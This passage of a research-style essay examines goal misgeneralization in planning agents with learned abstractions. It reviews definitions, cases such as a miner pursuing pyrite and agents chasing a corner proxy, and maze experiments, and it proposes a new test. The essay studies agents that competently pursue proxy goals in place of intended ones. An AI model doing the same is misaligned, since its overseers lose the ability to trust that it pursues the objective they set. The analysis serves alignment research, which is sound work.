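| Exploited latent model, Push-T | No (R) | Probably (R) | Largely (E) | No such part |
| Misread gold | No (E) | Yes, with a better one (E) | No such part | Yes (E) |

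The corridor agent would need to know the coin's position and also have either the true reward or some training with the coin elsewhere. Experimenters who swap only one part at a time would miss this, so they should also swap pairs. Supplying the true subgoal works immediately, because any level that passes down "cell 1" has already taken the coin into account.

For unreachable targets, the abstraction is the graph of checkpoints with its estimated distances. True distances would give every unreachable target a discount of zero, so the planner would ignore it. The experiments with the evaluator from *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* come close to replacing the subgoals, but the evaluator is a learned network that rejects only the bad targets it detects. The agents still chose unreachable targets even though they trained on the correct reward and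 had an exact test of whether a state matched a target.

The clearest replacement is on Push-T, where using real intermediate states instead of the planner's own subgoals raised success to 73.3%. In the gold-mining task, the robots trained on the true reward throughout. Both the robots with true labels and those that tracked their progress with a model of the whole history did well.

Giving the agent the true reward is not enough in any of the four cases. This is evidence against a biased reward model as the cause, but it doesn't distinguish a capability failure from a separate route, since we would expect it under both. Ngo and colleagues' planner suggests also testing whether a better transition model helps. In the Wall task, correcting Tian and colleagues' world model more than doubled the success rate, as expected of a capability failure. In TwoRoom, exact predictions slightly lowered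 the success rate and only a better measure of distance to the goal helped, so that agent behaved much more like one with a biased reward model.

*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) describes TheoryCoder, an agent that makes such repairs to its own world model, which is a computer program. When a plan turns out differently from the prediction, the language model GPT-4o receives the errors, grouped by the abstract action that produced them, and rewrites the program. In one puzzle, a rock pushed into goop disappears along with the goop. One of GPT-4o's revisions removed the rock but left the goop in place, and its fourth attempt got both right. TheoryCoder's goal stayed the same throughout, so this was a capability failure. The repair was possible because the program could express the missing fact. The corridor agent also gets evidence that its model is wrong when the predicted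 reward in cell 5 never comes, but its abstract states can't represent the reason.

### What the published definition covers

The replacement test alone can't determine the label, so it helps to look at what the agent was doing before the repair. Langosco and colleagues do this in their definition by comparing $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, for a goal-directed agent, with $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, for a fixed device.

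In the corridor, suppose a device is a rule assigning "left" or "right" to each cell, with all rules equally likely, and an agent picks one of the other cells at random and walks straight there. The walk from cell 3 to cell 5 involves two choices. A random device makes both with probability $p_{\text{dev}} = 1/4$, and a random agent heads for cell 5 with probability $p_{\text{agt}} = 1/4$, so two steps are too few to distinguish them. In a corridor of 21 cells, with the agent starting in the middle, the walk to the end takes ten steps. Then $p_{\text{dev}}$ is about 0.001 and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is 0.05, so the definition counts the walk as goal misgeneralization.

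The answer also depends on the observer's prior probabilities. "Always step right" is a very simple device, and it fits this walk perfectly. An observer who gave that one rule a prior probability of 10% would get a $p_{\text{dev}}$ of at least 0.1 and reach the opposite verdict. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define. In a maze with obstacles, the two explanations would predict different behavior, since a planner would go around a wall while the simple device would keep trying to step right.

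The definition gives mixed results for unreachable targets. In Langosco and colleagues' grid, the candidate goals are the accessible squares, so they don't include impossible targets. An agent that dithers because of an impossible target will probably look like a device. But an agent that walks to the square shown in a blocked target and lingers there will look goal-directed.

On Push-T, the environment stays the same and the search produces the unfamiliar inputs, so the definition arguably doesn't apply. If it did, the blurred subgoals and the drop in success would suggest a capability failure, but nobody has run the agent-or-device calculation on that planner.

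The miner that delivers pyrite looks thoroughly goal-directed, but it fails the definition for a different reason. It delivered pyrite in training too, and earned nothing for it. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) defines a misgeneralizing agent as one that maximises some other reward both in training and in use, where doing so is also the best behaviour for the true reward in training but not in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* similarly requires the agent to be optimal for the training objective in training, so the miner meets neither definition. The second paper also assumes that an agent is never mistaken about what it observes. If the label "gold" counts as an observation, this assumption rules out the miner's error.

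Of the four cases, only the corridor fits the definition well, and the table lists no experiments on it. The experiments in the table are on failures that fit the definition only sometimes or not at all.

Researchers don't always use the term "goal misgeneralization" this strictly. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, uses it for a decision-tree policy that gets stuck when the goal or the lava moves. Langosco and colleagues, however, counted dying or getting stuck as a capability failure in their CoinRun experiments.

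### Bad targets as both kinds of failure

Zhao's thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, contains the most direct discussion of goal misgeneralization in agents that plan over generated targets. The discussion is less than a page long, and Zhao explains that the research did not start from this distinction.

Zhao equates goal generalization with the validity of targets, so false beliefs about which targets are reachable count as both abstraction error and goal misgeneralization. By the same reasoning, a generator that hallucinated fewer targets would directly reduce goal misgeneralization, as does rejecting its bad targets.

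This mapping changes the meaning of "goal". Langosco and colleagues state in a footnote that they mean whatever an agent's behaviour optimises, not just goal states. Zhao's targets are states, or sets of states, that the agent aims for along the way. An agent could pick an absurd target and still have the right final goal. Skipper's plans, for example, end at the task's real goal even when a false shortcut leads there. Zhao's experiments measured how often plans contained unreachable targets and how well the agents did in new tasks, but not whether the agents' behaviour fitted some other final goal. They therefore support the claim about bad targets better than the claim about goal misgeneralization.

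Elsewhere in the thesis, Zhao reverses the usual order and describes goal misgeneralization as a form of delusional planning. That can't be right in general, because the CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal without planning.

### What current experiments study

Two of the largest recent experiments on goal misgeneralization use agents other than planners with learned abstractions, as we would expect of most such experiments if these planners are a neglected source of wrong goals.

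Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of grid maze. In one, a mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. The researchers call a level "distinguishing" if it rewards the true goal and the proxy differently, for example because the cheese is away from the corner. They varied the share of such levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

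When training levels were sampled at random, agents in the corner maze and the key maze pursued the proxy unless about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

The alternative methods store levels on which the agent has high estimated regret and train on those more often. In the corner maze, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the stored levels. When it was given the exact best possible score for each level, it prevented most of the problem in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. A more practical version estimates the best possible score from the highest score the agent has achieved. In the key maze, this estimate was poor, and this version of ACCEL did worse than random sampling.

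All these agents used PPO with a feed-forward network that mapped the grid straight to an action, with no planner, world model or subgoals. The researchers also assumed they could train agents in distinguishing levels and trust the reward there. An agent with a fixed abstraction that left out the cheese would gain little from those levels, however often the method selected them.

Brown and Young's 108 maze agents were also PPO networks without a planner. Each had 4.8 million parameters and trained on images of 8 by 8 mazes for 3 million steps per stage. Brown and Young enlarged the dataset to 298 agents by adding distracting objects, then tried to predict each agent's object preferences from its training history alone.

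Their model represents an agent's preferences with ten numbers, one per colour or shape, and simulates how training changes them. After training on a goal object with features $g$, and starting from no preferences, the predicted value of another object with features $x$ is

$$V(x)=c\,\frac{x^{\top}Mg}{g^{\top}Mg},$$

where $c$ is a constant and the matrix $M$ measures how similar the network finds different features. The model has 57 adjustable settings in all, shared by every agent. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two better than the simpler models they compared it with.

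The formula is relevant to the dispute even though these agents don't plan, because the wrong goals that training produces depend on which features the network treats as alike. In the extreme case, where the network can't distinguish $x$ from $g$, the formula gives both the same value. The robot that merges the depot and the loading bay is an example of this case, which is one end of a continuous scale rather than a separate category. That favours the view that such errors are ordinary goal misgeneralization. However, the evidence comes from only one network design and one algorithm, with a single training run for each agent.

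### Looking for counterexamples

A published experiment on goal misgeneralization in a planner with a learned abstraction would refute the claim that this topic is neglected. Six full-text searches of the preprint server arXiv in early December 2026 found none. Five searched for "goal misgeneralization" and either combined it with state abstraction, world models (such as Dreamer and MuZero) or hierarchy, options and subgoals, or restricted the results to 2025 and 2026. The sixth searched for "policy confounding". Among the results, only Ngo and colleagues' paper and Zhao's thesis connected goal misgeneralization with a planner. The searches did not cover the wider web, news or the forums where alignment researchers often publish first, so finding no such experiment is weak evidence of neglect.

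Some work, such as Shah and colleagues' flight assistant, comes close to showing goal misgeneralization caused by abstraction error. But the designers supplied the assistant's features and the error was in the learned weights, so it is a case of a biased reward model.

*HiPlan* (2025) reports failures in a hierarchical agent, built on a language model, that divides household tasks in a text-only world into milestones. When asked to fetch an apple, the agent sometimes picked up a tomato after repeatedly failing to find an apple. It also sometimes wrongly judged a milestone complete and moved to the next one. This second error resembles the miner's false belief that it has gold. Picking up the tomato looks more like competent pursuit of the wrong object, but the researchers describe it as settling for a plausible substitute, and they don't report what the agent would do if it could see both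 an apple and a tomato.

Other researchers study the same failures without calling them goal misgeneralization. Suau and colleagues write about policy confounding, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes "hallucinated planning under model misspecification" as the principal failure mode of planning with learned models. Although the individual errors have had plenty of attention, no one seems to have tested whether they leave an agent competently pursuing a different goal.

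The mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues would suit such a test. An experimenter could give the mouse a planner and train its encoder only on levels with the cheese in the corner. Two groups of agents would then train on levels with the cheese elsewhere, one with the encoder frozen and the other with it still trainable. If both groups learned to find the cheese, there would be little reason to treat the abstraction as a separate route. If the frozen group kept going to the corner, the experimenter could replace its encoder with the true state and train it again on the same levels to see whether the abstraction was the cause.
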